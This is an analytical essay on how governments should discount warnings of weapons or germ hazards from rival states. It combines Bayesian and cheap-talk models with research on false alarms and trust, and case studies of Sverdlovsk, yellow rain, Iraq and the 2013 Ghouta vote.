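The top line is the chance of a true warning, and the bottom line is the chance of any warning, true or false.

If the hazard is real in 10% of situations (p = 0.10) and the rival warns of 90% of real hazards (h = 0.9), the rival gives 90 true warnings in 1,000 situations. The number of false warnings depends on f, the share of the 900 situations without a hazard in which the rival warns anyway. If f is 0.05, it gives 45 false warnings, so 90 of its 135 warnings are true, and a warning should raise belief in the hazard from 0.10 to 0.67. If f is 0.5, it gives 450 false warnings, and belief should rise only to 0.17. If f is 0.9, the rival is equally likely to warn whether or not there is a hazard, so belief should stay at 0.10.

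The share of warnings that turn out to be false can be much higher than f. When f is 0.05, a third of the warnings are false alarms, because situations without a hazard are nine times as common as situations with one. A source can therefore be very good even if a third of its warnings are false.

If a rival is more likely to issue a warning when the hazard is absent (f) than when it is real (h), its warning should lower belief in the hazard. This could happen with a state that tends to withhold true charges, as the Soviet Union seems to have done at the Tokyo tribunal.

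The rival's silence also becomes less informative as f rises. If no warning comes, the government can lower its belief from 0.10 to about 0.01 when f is 0.05, but has no reason to change it when f is 0.9.

Suppose the government then finds its own evidence, such as a cluster of patients downwind of the laboratory, and this evidence is 20 times as likely if the hazard is real as if it is not (an illustrative figure). At f = 0.5, the odds after the warning were one to five. Multiplying by 20 makes them four to one, so belief in the hazard rises from 0.17 to 0.80.

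| f | Belief after the warning | Belief after the warning and the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

Even when the warning is worthless, the evidence alone takes belief in the hazard to 0.69. But the evidence has to be independent, meaning the accuser could not have produced it without a real hazard. Needham's commission in Korea relied on samples whose history it knew only from its hosts. If the hosts could have supplied such samples whether or not the hazard was real, the samples were no better evidence than the accusation.

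### When to act

A government may have good reason to act on a warning that it thinks is probably false. Suppose that acting means a loss of C whether or not the hazard is real, but prevents a loss of L if it is. Acting is then better on average than not acting when the government's degree of belief that the hazard is real exceeds C divided by L.

If a vaccination campaign would cost $30 million and avert a loss of $100 million, the threshold is 0.3. The discounted warning raises the probability only to 0.17, which is too low to justify the campaign. If testing travellers and alerting hospitals would avert the same loss for $10 million, the threshold is 0.1 and the warning justifies acting. Without the warning, the government would only have broken even, because the original probability was 0.10. If these precautions had cost $5 million, the government should have taken them before the warning.

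Discounting a warning therefore means giving it less weight, not ignoring it, and the right discount depends on f. Ignoring it is correct only when the rival would have been just as likely to say the same thing if there were no hazard, or when knowing whether the hazard is real would not change what the listener does.

The threshold also depends on the response. An inspection usually takes few resources, so even a small chance of a real leak can justify one. Sanctions or an air strike would do great harm if the charge were false, and C should include that harm. It is consistent for a government to test its own water supply because of a rival's claim but refuse to join the rival in punishing anyone.

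A warning that doesn't change a government's beliefs may still be useful if it names a place, because the government can look there and may find out whether the warning is true.

### Cheap talk

In the example, f was given, but a real accuser chooses when to warn and takes the listener's likely reaction into account. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing simply by making it, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such statements can carry information if the two sides want similar enough things. In its model, the speaker knows something that the listener does not, and the listener chooses an action that affects both. The speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and communication can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

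Suppose, for example, that a hazard's severity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The listener wants a response that matches the severity exactly, while the accuser always wants one 10 points stronger. If the listener believed exact figures, the accuser would add 10 to each. The listener would learn to subtract 10, the accuser would add 20, and the figures would soon carry no information about severity.

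Two vague words can still be informative, however. Suppose the accuser says "minor" when the severity is below 30 and "serious" when it is above 30, and the listener responds at the middle of each range, 15 or 65. At a severity of exactly 30, the accuser wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 it prefers the weaker response and above 30 the stronger one, so it has no reason to lie. But if the accuser wants a response 20 points too strong, the dividing line falls to 10 and it calls almost every hazard "serious". At 25 points, the listener can't learn anything from what the accuser says.

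Rivals often have sharply opposed interests. Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes that in highly adversarial settings, a threat sometimes cannot change what the other side thinks if the sender loses nothing by making it. But he also describes several ways diplomacy can work without such a loss, even in private between adversaries. Rivals may also share an interest in one matter but not another. A warning about a contagious germ that could reach both countries deserves more attention than a charge whose only likely effect is to embarrass one of them.

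According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theory about communication assumes either that people can lie freely or that they can only withhold facts that others can verify. Weapons-hazard allegations usually fall between these two cases. Making a charge carries no risk by itself, but an accuser who names a building, hands over documents or invites inspectors takes a risk if the charge is false. Details that nobody can check add no such risk, however many there are.

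### Building credibility and spending it

A rival may tell the truth now so that it will be believed later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and even a hostile speaker may do this until the time comes to "cash in" on that trust. The CIA's *Observations on Double Agent* describes the Soviet intelligence services as willing to give up valuable information through an important double agent so that the other side would trust him.

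Suppose the listener thinks a source is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic. An honest source gives warnings with the good figures used earlier (h = 0.9 and f = 0.05), while an opportunist always gives the big warning. Averaging the two gives an h of 0.95 and an f of about 0.53, so a warning raises the listener's belief from 0.10 to only 0.17. An even chance that the source is an opportunist therefore weakens a warning nearly as much as the f of 0.5 in the earlier example, even without proof that the source lies.

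Now suppose the source first reports accurately on three small matters that the listener can check. An honest source gets them all right, and the listener expects an opportunist to tell the truth about half the time. Each accurate report doubles the odds that the source is honest, so after three they are eight to one. If the source now gives the big warning, the listener's belief in it rises to 0.39. That is above the 0.3 threshold, so the listener pays for the vaccination campaign, even if the source is an opportunist and the warning is false.

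When the lie comes out, the odds that the source is honest fall to two to five, and the next big warning raises belief in the hazard only to 0.13. The odds stay above zero because an honest source also raises a false alarm now and then. Three further accurate reports would bring them back to about three to one. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) found the same problem in a model of financial tips, where a dishonest insider can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out because even honest insiders are sometimes wrong. An intelligence agency is in a similar position, since it can always say it made an honest mistake.

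Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) applies the idea of reputation to states. In her theory, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future, so states have a reason to be honest now. People do seem to protect their credibility when they know they will need it. In an experiment reported in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), a leader knew more than the followers about a joint investment and often stood to gain more from it. Leaders sometimes held back advice to invest, even though giving it might have earned them money. But this was a laboratory experiment, and a government that expects to lose office next year may care less about whether anyone believes its successor.

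The listener might try to strengthen this incentive by vowing never to believe a proven liar again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) explains why this vow is hard to keep. If the liar is the only expert available, ignoring it permanently hurts the listener too, and eventually both sides would rather start talking again. A speaker who expects this has less to fear from being caught, so the listener cannot get the best outcome a permanent threat would have achieved. A government with its own satellites or scientists has less need to forgive the liar.

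Complete disbelief also tends to sustain itself. If the listener ignores everything a rival says, the rival gains nothing by keeping its warnings honest and may as well use them to entertain its own public. The listener then has good reason to keep ignoring them, and both lose a channel they might need in a real emergency.

### How a lie can pay when nobody believes it

Suppose that reports of germ leaks usually come from careful health agencies, for which f is 0.05. A propagandist then starts planting similar reports half the time, whether or not there has been a leak. A listener who hears that there are reports of a leak, but cannot tell where they came from, should now raise their belief in a leak only to 0.17, instead of 0.67. The agencies' warnings have become much less persuasive, even though they are as accurate as before.

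Planted reports can weaken trust in real warnings even if the listener believes none of them. A state hiding a real leak would benefit, because the next accurate report about it would sound like the planted ones. It would also benefit if the listener stopped trying to tell true reports from false ones.

This works only if listeners confuse the sources. If they can recognise the propagandist's reports and set them aside, f stays at 0.05 for everyone else and the propagandist damages only its own credibility. Hiding the source of a charge, as the KGB did with the letter in the *Patriot*, helps the charge spread. Once people discover the trick, it also gives them a reason to wonder who is behind the next letter. The formula shows only that audiences who could not tell the sources apart would have good reason to distrust honest ones too. Measurements are needed to find out whether they do. The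 KGB's surviving telegrams about AIDS do not mention a plan to create such distrust.

The damage can also affect the people who give warnings. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) studied an honest adviser who shares the listener's goals but might be mistaken for someone who always argues for one side. One example is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism.

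Applied to warnings, his formulas show that an honest adviser can lose credibility by raising the alarm, even when she is right. Suppose that the adviser's information is right three times out of four, and that the listener thinks she is equally likely to be honest or biased towards raising the alarm. A biased adviser who cares equally about the current decision and the next one will always raise the alarm. If the honest adviser warns and is right, the listener's confidence in her honesty falls from 50 per cent to 43 per cent, because a biased adviser would have been more likely to give that warning. If she warns and is wrong, it falls to 20 per cent. If she reports no danger, it rises to 100 per cent, even if the danger then appears.

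An adviser who wants people to listen to her next year therefore has a reason to keep quiet now. In Morris's model, if she cares enough about future decisions, her advice conveys no information. A scientist who finds real evidence against the United States but doesn't want to sound like a Russian spokesman is in much the same position. False charges can thus lower h as well as raise f.

The result depends on the adviser being able to offer only her opinion. If she could prove what she had seen, concern for her reputation would keep her honest. Listeners must also suspect bias in only one direction. In a simple version of the model where some advisers always raise the alarm and others always deny the danger, reassurance no longer proves that an adviser is honest, and the honest adviser can tell the truth.

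### Where the model is weak

People who apply the formula correctly can still disagree. With h at 0.9 and f at 0.5, a warning raises a starting probability of 0.01 to only about 0.02, but raises one of 0.5 to 0.64. Rivals usually start with very different probabilities, partly because each has been listening to its own side. They also disagree about f, which an accuser's ally may put at 0.05 and a friend of the accused at 0.9. In the main example, the ally would end at 0.67 and the friend at 0.10. Independent evidence would bring them closer, to 0.98 and 0.69, but only if both accept that it is independent.

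Different parts of the same government can also say different things. In 1952 the head of the Chinese army's medical service in Korea found no dangerous bacteria on the insects, while his government was telling the world about germ raids. In 2026 the American intelligence director's office and the Pentagon gave very different impressions of the same laboratories. It therefore makes sense to keep a separate f for each ministry, and perhaps for each official. But a government can order its more trusted offices to repeat a lie. Soviet physicians whom foreign colleagues respected presented the tainted-meat explanation for Sverdlovsk, and they may have believed it.

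The same speaker can be reliable on one subject and not on another. A state that reports an outbreak on its own territory usually loses trade and tourists, so it has little reason to invent one. The same state may readily make false claims about a laboratory its enemy funds. How far to discount a warning should therefore depend on what the speaker gains by giving it, and a general reputation for lying is only a rough guide.

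It is also hard to estimate f, because it depends on how often the rival could have made a false charge as well as how often it did. Historians have counted some of the charges, but nobody has counted the opportunities. Two false charges in two opportunities would suggest that f is close to 1, while two in 40 would suggest 0.05.

The reputation models also assume that the truth comes out soon after each message. In Morris's model, everyone learns it before the next round. The Soviet documents on the Korean charges surfaced 45 years after the accusations, when most of the people responsible were dead. If a lie stays hidden for that long, fear of losing credibility will do little to prevent it.

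A government can still use the formula without an exact figure for f, by calculating how low f must be for each measure to be worth paying for. With p at 0.10 and h at 0.9, the $30 million vaccination campaign is worth paying for only if f is below about 0.23, and the $10 million precautions are worth paying for if f is below 0.9. Officials who disagree about whether a rival's f is 0.4 or 0.7 can therefore agree to alert the hospitals and hold off on the vaccinations until they have evidence of their own.

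## Do false alarms and deceptions measurably reduce trust?

Bayes' rule shows how much a careful listener should discount warnings from a source with a record of false alarms. Most of the evidence on whether people actually do this comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and record which ones were wrong. There is much less evidence about deliberate lies, and very little about governments.

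### False alarms in the laboratory

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, ran the classic experiments on false alarms and described them in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers that a painful shock was coming and then cancelled it. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, every false alarm made the warnings less credible to them. But the volunteers presumably had little information besides the alarm itself. Someone who hears a tornado siren can look at the sky or ring a neighbour, so the effect may be weaker outside a laboratory.

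Nautilus also describes a newer online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023). Participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against extreme ones. Those whose forecasts often raised false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Participants whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons had stopped trusting the reassuring forecasts, and they bought more protection whether or not the forecast contained a warning. An unreliable source can therefore make people more or less careful, depending on whether it tends to miss threats or raise false alarms.

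Not every experiment finds much of an effect. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested decisions about winter weather and found that lowering the false-alarm rate (the share of warnings that no hazard follows) did not significantly increase compliance. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, reviews this literature and concludes that whether a "cry wolf" effect exists is still debatable.

### Tornado warnings

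About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate (a typical amount of variation between areas) was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more expected injuries.

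These are large effects on an important outcome, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard the warnings. They inferred that false alarms had made people slower to take shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also be more dangerous for reasons their calculation did not include.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. They collected the answers within a month of each event and compared the actions people reported with each county's actual false-alarm rate, averaged over three years. Their figures imply that a rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39 per cent lower odds of taking shelter. They believed this was the first direct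 quantitative evidence of the link, and they urged significant caution in interpreting it.

One reason for caution is that residents did not know their county's false-alarm rate. Asked how frequent false alarms were on a scale from one to ten, 65 per cent answered one or two, although more than half of all warnings were false in most areas. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act than people who thought they were rare. If residents had been consciously discounting an unreliable source, the rate they believed in should have mattered more than the real one. People may remember being let down without keeping count, or counties with high rates may differ in some other way, such as having weak, short-lived tornadoes that give people little reason to shelter.

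Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link. They ran four online surveys of more than 4,000 adults in twelve south-eastern states in summer 2016, including about 1,000 who lived in mobile homes, which are especially dangerous in a tornado. In the average respondent's county, about 87 per cent of tornado warnings over the previous five years had been false, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Yet respondents estimated, on average, that only 39 per cent of warnings were false, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual rates. Neither the actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on warnings.

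Chance alone probably does not explain why the two surveys disagree. Trainor and colleagues found that the odds of acting were 18 per cent lower for every ten-point increase in the false-alarm rate, but the figures from Lim and colleagues imply odds 3 to 6 per cent higher. The usual margins of error around the Lim estimates allow for a fall of about 6 per cent at most. The surveys also covered different regions, and Lim and colleagues relied on people remembering warnings that might have come much longer ago than those in the Trainor survey.

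In the 2019 study, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action, with odds about 1 per cent higher for each extra percentage point in their estimate. Lim and colleagues call this puzzling. One possible explanation is that the action came first. Someone who goes to the basement at every warning is more likely to notice how often nothing happens than someone who ignores the siren.

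Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 per cent of respondents agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44 per cent said they would be more critical of those warnings and 55 per cent said they would look for more information before acting. These answers are compatible, since a person can become more alert to warnings and less willing to take them on trust. But people are poor judges of what they will do in an emergency, and some may have said they would listen because it sounds responsible.

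### Why the findings differ

Breznitz measured belief in the next warning, while the tornado studies measured deaths or what people remembered doing. People can believe warnings less and still take shelter, because sheltering takes so little time and effort that it is sensible even if only one warning in eight is real. A study of behaviour could therefore find no effect even though false alarms had reduced people's belief in warnings.

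Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied trust itself in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust went with weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. Because the survey measured intentions and not what people had done, it supports the "cry wolf" claim that false alarms reduce trust better than the claim that people then ignore real warnings.

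People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 per cent of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning without just cause, and some of them thought that someone had lied. A further 7 per cent described a malfunction or a test of the sirens. A person who heard ten warnings with no tornado might therefore report no false alarms if they thought each warning was justified. Respondents who trusted their local weather providers reported fewer false alarms, which could be because trust makes people forgiving or because false alarms erode trust.

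A single false alarm may do little damage to trust. In January 2025 the authorities accidentally sent a wildfire alert to all of Los Angeles County. In a conference poster, *From fire to fault*, Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues (2025) report that the mistake had little effect on trust in the alert system. The least satisfied people were those who had to evacuate after a late alert or none at all.

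In Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington state, the dam-failure siren sounded falsely eight times in four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site, and he told Nautilus that nobody else was coming. This is an anecdote from one town, but the conditions resembled those in Breznitz's laboratory. The warnings came from the same source about the same specific threat, and no real event occurred in between to restore the source's credibility.

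People may also stop responding to alerts because they are tired. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used phone location data to track how people moved after more than 3,000 alerts. In an earlier version, *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, they report that people sought shelter quickly at first but responded less as the war went on. Neither adjustment to the alerts' accuracy nor better ways of sheltering explained the decline. Responses were weakest when people had lived under a state of emergency for a long time. They estimate that a sustained response could have prevented another 8 to 15 per cent of civilian casualties in the later periods.

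The Ukrainian result suggests that a fall in response to warnings is not always a loss of trust. Someone who has spent a year going down to a cellar may fully believe the siren and still stay in bed. Similarly, public interest in weapons-hazard allegations could fade from boredom after a long run of them, even if nobody has decided that the accusers are lying.

These findings apply only loosely to weapons-hazard allegations. Forecasters have no motive to invent a tornado, and everyone learns within hours whether one came. Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude when a warning proved false, with no significant increase in anger. People would probably feel differently if they discovered that a government had frightened them on purpose, though they may never find out.

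### Trust in the accused

*Are HIV/AIDS Conspiracy Beliefs a Barrier to HIV Prevention Among African Americans?* by Bogart and Thorburn (2005) is the best-known survey on belief in a man-made AIDS virus. They interviewed 500 African Americans aged 15 to 44 by telephone. Nearly half agreed that HIV was man-made, about a quarter agreed that a government laboratory had produced it, and 12 per cent agreed that the CIA had created and spread it. Men with stronger conspiracy beliefs had more negative attitudes to condoms and used them less consistently, even after the researchers allowed for income, education, perceived risk and several other factors. They found no such link among women.

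A later study came closer to measuring behaviour directly. Bogart and colleagues (2010) followed 214 African American men taking HIV medicine and used electronic pill-bottle caps to record when each man opened his bottle. Over a month, men who believed conspiracy theories about the treatment, such as that patients were guinea pigs for the government, were less likely to take it as prescribed. Beliefs about where the virus came from mattered less than beliefs about the medicine, presumably because a man who thinks the Pentagon made HIV can still want treatment.

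Neither study can show that the KGB's AIDS campaign caused the harm, because the surveys came about 20 years after it and many respondents had other grounds for suspicion. In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2018) estimated the damage from a real abuse, the Tuskegee syphilis study, after the press exposed it in 1972. They compared black men by distance from Tuskegee, because those who lived nearer were likely to identify more closely with the victims. Among older black men, the disclosure was associated with more mistrust of medicine, fewer visits to doctors and higher mortality. They estimate that it reduced black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years.

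If that estimate is even roughly right, people had lost a great deal of trust before anyone had heard of AIDS, and that loss could have produced the pattern in the surveys even without the KGB's campaign. To isolate the campaign's effect, researchers would need to compare people who encountered its stories with similar people who did not, preferably with a survey from before 1983. No such comparison appears to exist. The campaign may still have done serious harm, perhaps more in countries where no similar rumour had spread before.

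### A true deception in Pakistan

The evidence is better on how a real deception can affect trust. While searching for Osama bin Laden, the CIA had a Pakistani doctor run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad, hoping to obtain DNA from the people in bin Laden's compound. The Pakistani public learned about this in July 2011, and the Taliban used the news in a campaign to discredit vaccines and the people who gave them.

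Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022, *In Vaccines We Trust?*) measured how the news affected children's vaccinations. They compared children young enough to be affected with older children, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. They expected the Taliban's message to persuade more parents where support was high. Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20 per cent for each additional standard deviation of support.

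This design is stronger than a single survey because it removes differences that existed between districts before the disclosure, such as parents in one district having always been more suspicious of doctors. But the study only compares districts, so it does not measure the total fall in Pakistan. It also cannot fully separate the effect of the CIA's deception from that of the Taliban's propaganda about it, since both reached parents at nearly the same time. Militants began killing vaccination workers in late 2012, so fear may have contributed to any decline after that.

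The parents were reacting to a real American deception, though the Taliban drew false conclusions from it about vaccines in general. The parents lost trust in ordinary vaccination workers, who had deceived nobody. This is probably the clearest measurement of one organization's deception damaging trust in others that do similar work. People might respond differently to warnings than to offers of medicine, but the finding makes it more plausible that one accuser's deception also reduces trust in other accusers.

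In 2014 the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover, but this promise would have done little to reassure parents who doubted the CIA's word.

### Dismissing true evidence as fake

False stories may also help people who want to deny true ones. Once the public knows that fakes are common, a guilty person can claim that genuine evidence is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend."

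Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, published online in 2024. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw the politician falsely call the story misinformation, while others saw an apology or no response. In the false denials, the politician sometimes claimed that nobody can know what is true any more and sometimes urged supporters to rally against opponents.

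Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician, including among supporters of the other party, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. The denials worked on participants who had read about the scandal but were largely ineffective on those who had watched a video of it. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

Reports about germ laboratories usually consist of documents and expert descriptions, so the result for written reports is more relevant. It suggests that an accused government could gain, at least with its own public, by calling a true report disinformation. The finding about video may be out of date because its data predate the spread of cheap, convincing AI-generated video.

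However, the experiments did not vary how many false stories participants had heard before. They show that calling a story fake works, but not that it works better after people have heard several false ones, as the argument about false allegations requires. Foreign governments might also benefit less from this tactic than American politicians, since few participants would have felt any loyalty to them.

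In *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism*, Hoes and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong fact-checks, tips on spotting false news or media coverage of misinformation. All three made people less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones. A government that publicises a rival's false charges may therefore make its own true warnings a little harder to believe. This drawback has to be weighed against the benefits of exposing false charges, but it does not justify leaving them unanswered.

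### Trust between governments

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a government's past conduct affects its credibility, but they have almost always focused on the credibility of threats. They ask whether a state that backed down in one crisis will have trouble convincing others that it will fight in the next.

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied crises before the First World War and concluded that reputations form much less readily than leaders fear. He argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. A rival that stands firm therefore seems stubborn, but one that backs down seems to have had no choice and does not get a reputation for weakness. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that leaders in the crises of the 1930s and in those over Berlin and Cuba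 judged one another mainly by present power and interests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly threatened action over Berlin and let his deadlines pass, but Western leaders still took his next threat seriously.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, replied that crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation, because a state known for firmness may never be challenged and so leave no crisis to study. They analysed data on military disputes between states and found that countries which had backed down were more likely to face later challenges. This association may not be causal, since a hidden weakness might lead a state both to back down and to attract challengers, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that past conduct hardly matters. Press's evidence about what leaders said in a crisis can also be accurate without settling the dispute,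 because leaders may judge a rival's interests by its past behaviour.

Evidence about resolve bears indirectly on hazard warnings. A reputation for resolve concerns whether a state will carry out its threats, while a warning about a laboratory depends on whether the state is telling the truth about somebody else. A government could carry out every threat and still lie about germs. Mercer's argument might predict a different result for honesty, though he did not test this. Because a rival's lie is unwelcome, listeners would attribute it to the rival's character, and a reputation for lying would form easily.

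No published study appears to measure whether governments discount a rival's hazard warnings because earlier ones were false. This would be hard to measure from historical records, because there have been few such warnings, officials usually keep their assessments secret, and often nobody outside the accused state knows whether the hazard was real. An experiment would be easier. Researchers could show officials an invented warning about a germ leak, vary only the accuser's record, and ask how likely the leak is and whether they would alert hospitals. A second version could keep the accuser's record clean and vary how many false warnings other states had given. That would show whether the officials' distrust spreads to honest accusers, though only for a warning they knew to be imaginary.

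## Have true warnings been dismissed because of earlier false ones?

No experiment has tested this on officials, so the best evidence comes from cases in which people disbelieved a real warning. An earlier falsehood is to blame only if the warning was true, somebody dismissed it, and the falsehood was among their reasons. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because people who doubt a warning usually have several reasons.

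### Sverdlovsk

Reports of an anthrax epidemic in Sverdlovsk reached the Western press in early 1980, nearly a year after the deaths. In March the American government said publicly that it suspected a leak of germs from a military site. The charge looked convenient for Washington because it came three months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet journals replied that people had caught the disease from infected meat and sick animals.

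Outsiders could check almost none of this because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records and foreigners could not visit the city. The Soviet explanation also contained a good deal of truth. According to Meselson and colleagues, anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city died of it in April 1979. Newspapers and posters warned residents about uninspected meat, and officials burned such meat at road checkpoints. A resident could have described all this honestly to a foreigner. But the animals had died in villages downwind of the laboratory, killed by the same cloud of spores that infected people in the city.

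Medical knowledge also seemed to support the meat story. The usual estimate, based on very few cases, was that people fall ill two to six days after inhaling anthrax, but in Sverdlovsk people were still falling ill in mid-May. If the estimate was right, a single leak in early April could not explain those cases, while bad meat still in circulation could. The estimate turned out to be too short. Meselson's team concluded that the longest incubation period among those who died was 43 days, which agrees with experiments showing that spores can survive for weeks in the lungs of monkeys.

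The Soviet physicians who visited the United States in 1988 also gave exact figures: 79 intestinal cases, 64 of them fatal, and 17 skin cases, none fatal. Their meetings left four of the later investigators thinking the meat explanation was plausible.

The autopsies contradicted this explanation. Russian pathologists had kept notes on 42 of them, and Meselson (1993) reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that the victims had inhaled the spores. The team then dated the exposure in its 1994 study. It had home and work addresses for 66 patients and could place 57 of them, during the day, in a strip about four kilometres long that began at the military laboratory. Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended reserve classes at an army base inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day but hardly ever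 again that month. In The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Meselson called the result "definitive proof".

By then the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had more or less admitted it. A newspaper quoted him in May 1992 as saying that the KGB had conceded that "our military developments were the cause". A few months later, the head of his committee on disarmament said he doubted it. Yeltsin's statement was useful but not decisive because, unlike the wind records, it depended on his credibility. He had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, and in 1992 he had political reasons to expose the old regime.

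The study established where the spores came from but not what the laboratory was doing with them. Infection Control Today, relying partly on Ken Alibek, a former scientist in the Soviet programme, attributes the leak to a faulty filter at a plant producing spores.

Serious people doubted this true warning for years, but they had good reasons that would have applied to any accuser, such as the lack of access, the dead sheep and the long series of cases. If an earlier American falsehood added to their doubts, it was most likely the charge about yellow rain.

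### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had been saying that aircraft released a yellow substance and that people then vomited, bled and died. The US government said that the Soviet Union was supplying toxins made from moulds to its allies in Laos and Cambodia, and later put the deaths in Laos alone at more than 6,000. The first physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia on which an American laboratory had found such toxins.

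Refugees brought out leaves with yellow spots, which turned out under a microscope to be mostly pollen. The grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them. Meselson and several colleagues, including the bee specialist Thomas Seeley, argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in large numbers and defecate in flight. Some of the team were caught in a shower of these droppings in Thailand in 1984. British government scientists tested many more samples and found no toxins, and American investigators in Thailand had trouble confirming the refugees' stories.

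Bee droppings explain the spots but not the illnesses. The Hmong were fleeing a war in which malnutrition and disease killed many people, and some attacks may have involved tear gas or another chemical that nobody sampled. A few laboratories reported toxins in blood and urine from alleged victims, which critics attribute to mouldy food or errors. The US government has never withdrawn the charge, and some researchers who have studied its files still think there were chemical attacks of some kind. Very little evidence still supports the specific claim that the Soviet Union supplied mould toxins for use as weapons. Haig's officials probably believed that claim, which would make it a mistake rather than disinformation.

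This weak charge cannot explain the first doubts about the stronger Sverdlovsk charge, which Washington made 18 months before Haig spoke, but it could have added to later doubts. In 1984 the Reagan administration listed both charges in the same report on Soviet treaty violations, which encouraged readers to judge them together. Two of the four scientists who found the meat story plausible in 1988, Meselson and the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, had also worked on the bee explanation. They had seen American officials make a serious error about a Soviet weapon, and this probably affected how they judged the Sverdlovsk charge.

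There is no direct evidence that the yellow rain dispute led the team to doubt the American charge about Sverdlovsk. The 1994 paper describes the team's impression of the Soviet account without mentioning yellow rain. Meselson had also kept asking Soviet officials to let independent scientists into Sverdlovsk, which he would probably not have done if he had dismissed the American charge. Those doubts probably caused little delay, because the team could not do its study until it got into the city in 1992.

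### Iraq and the Ghouta vote

In 2002 and early 2003, the American and British governments said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. An important part of the evidence for the biological weapons came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories and later admitted he had made them up. After the invasion, the American-led search found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. Most of the officials involved probably believed Iraq had the weapons, but they expressed much more certainty in public than the intelligence justified.

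The House of Commons approved the Iraq war on 18 March 2003 by 412 votes to 149. Jack Straw, who gave the last speech that day as foreign secretary, was still an MP when the next case, Syria, arose. He recalled the 2003 vote in the Commons debate on Syria (Hansard, *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons Debate*, 2013).

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400. Eight days later, the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to agree in principle to military action against Bashar al-Assad's government.

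Cameron's speech, in Hansard's *House of Commons* (2013), shows how much he expected Iraq to count against him. He told MPs that "the well of public opinion was well and truly poisoned by the Iraq episode". He said he had explained this to President Obama, and that Britain would have to move in steps because of it. The false alarm of 2003 had already slowed the government before the debate began, since his motion promised to wait for the UN inspectors and to hold a second vote before any British forces took part.

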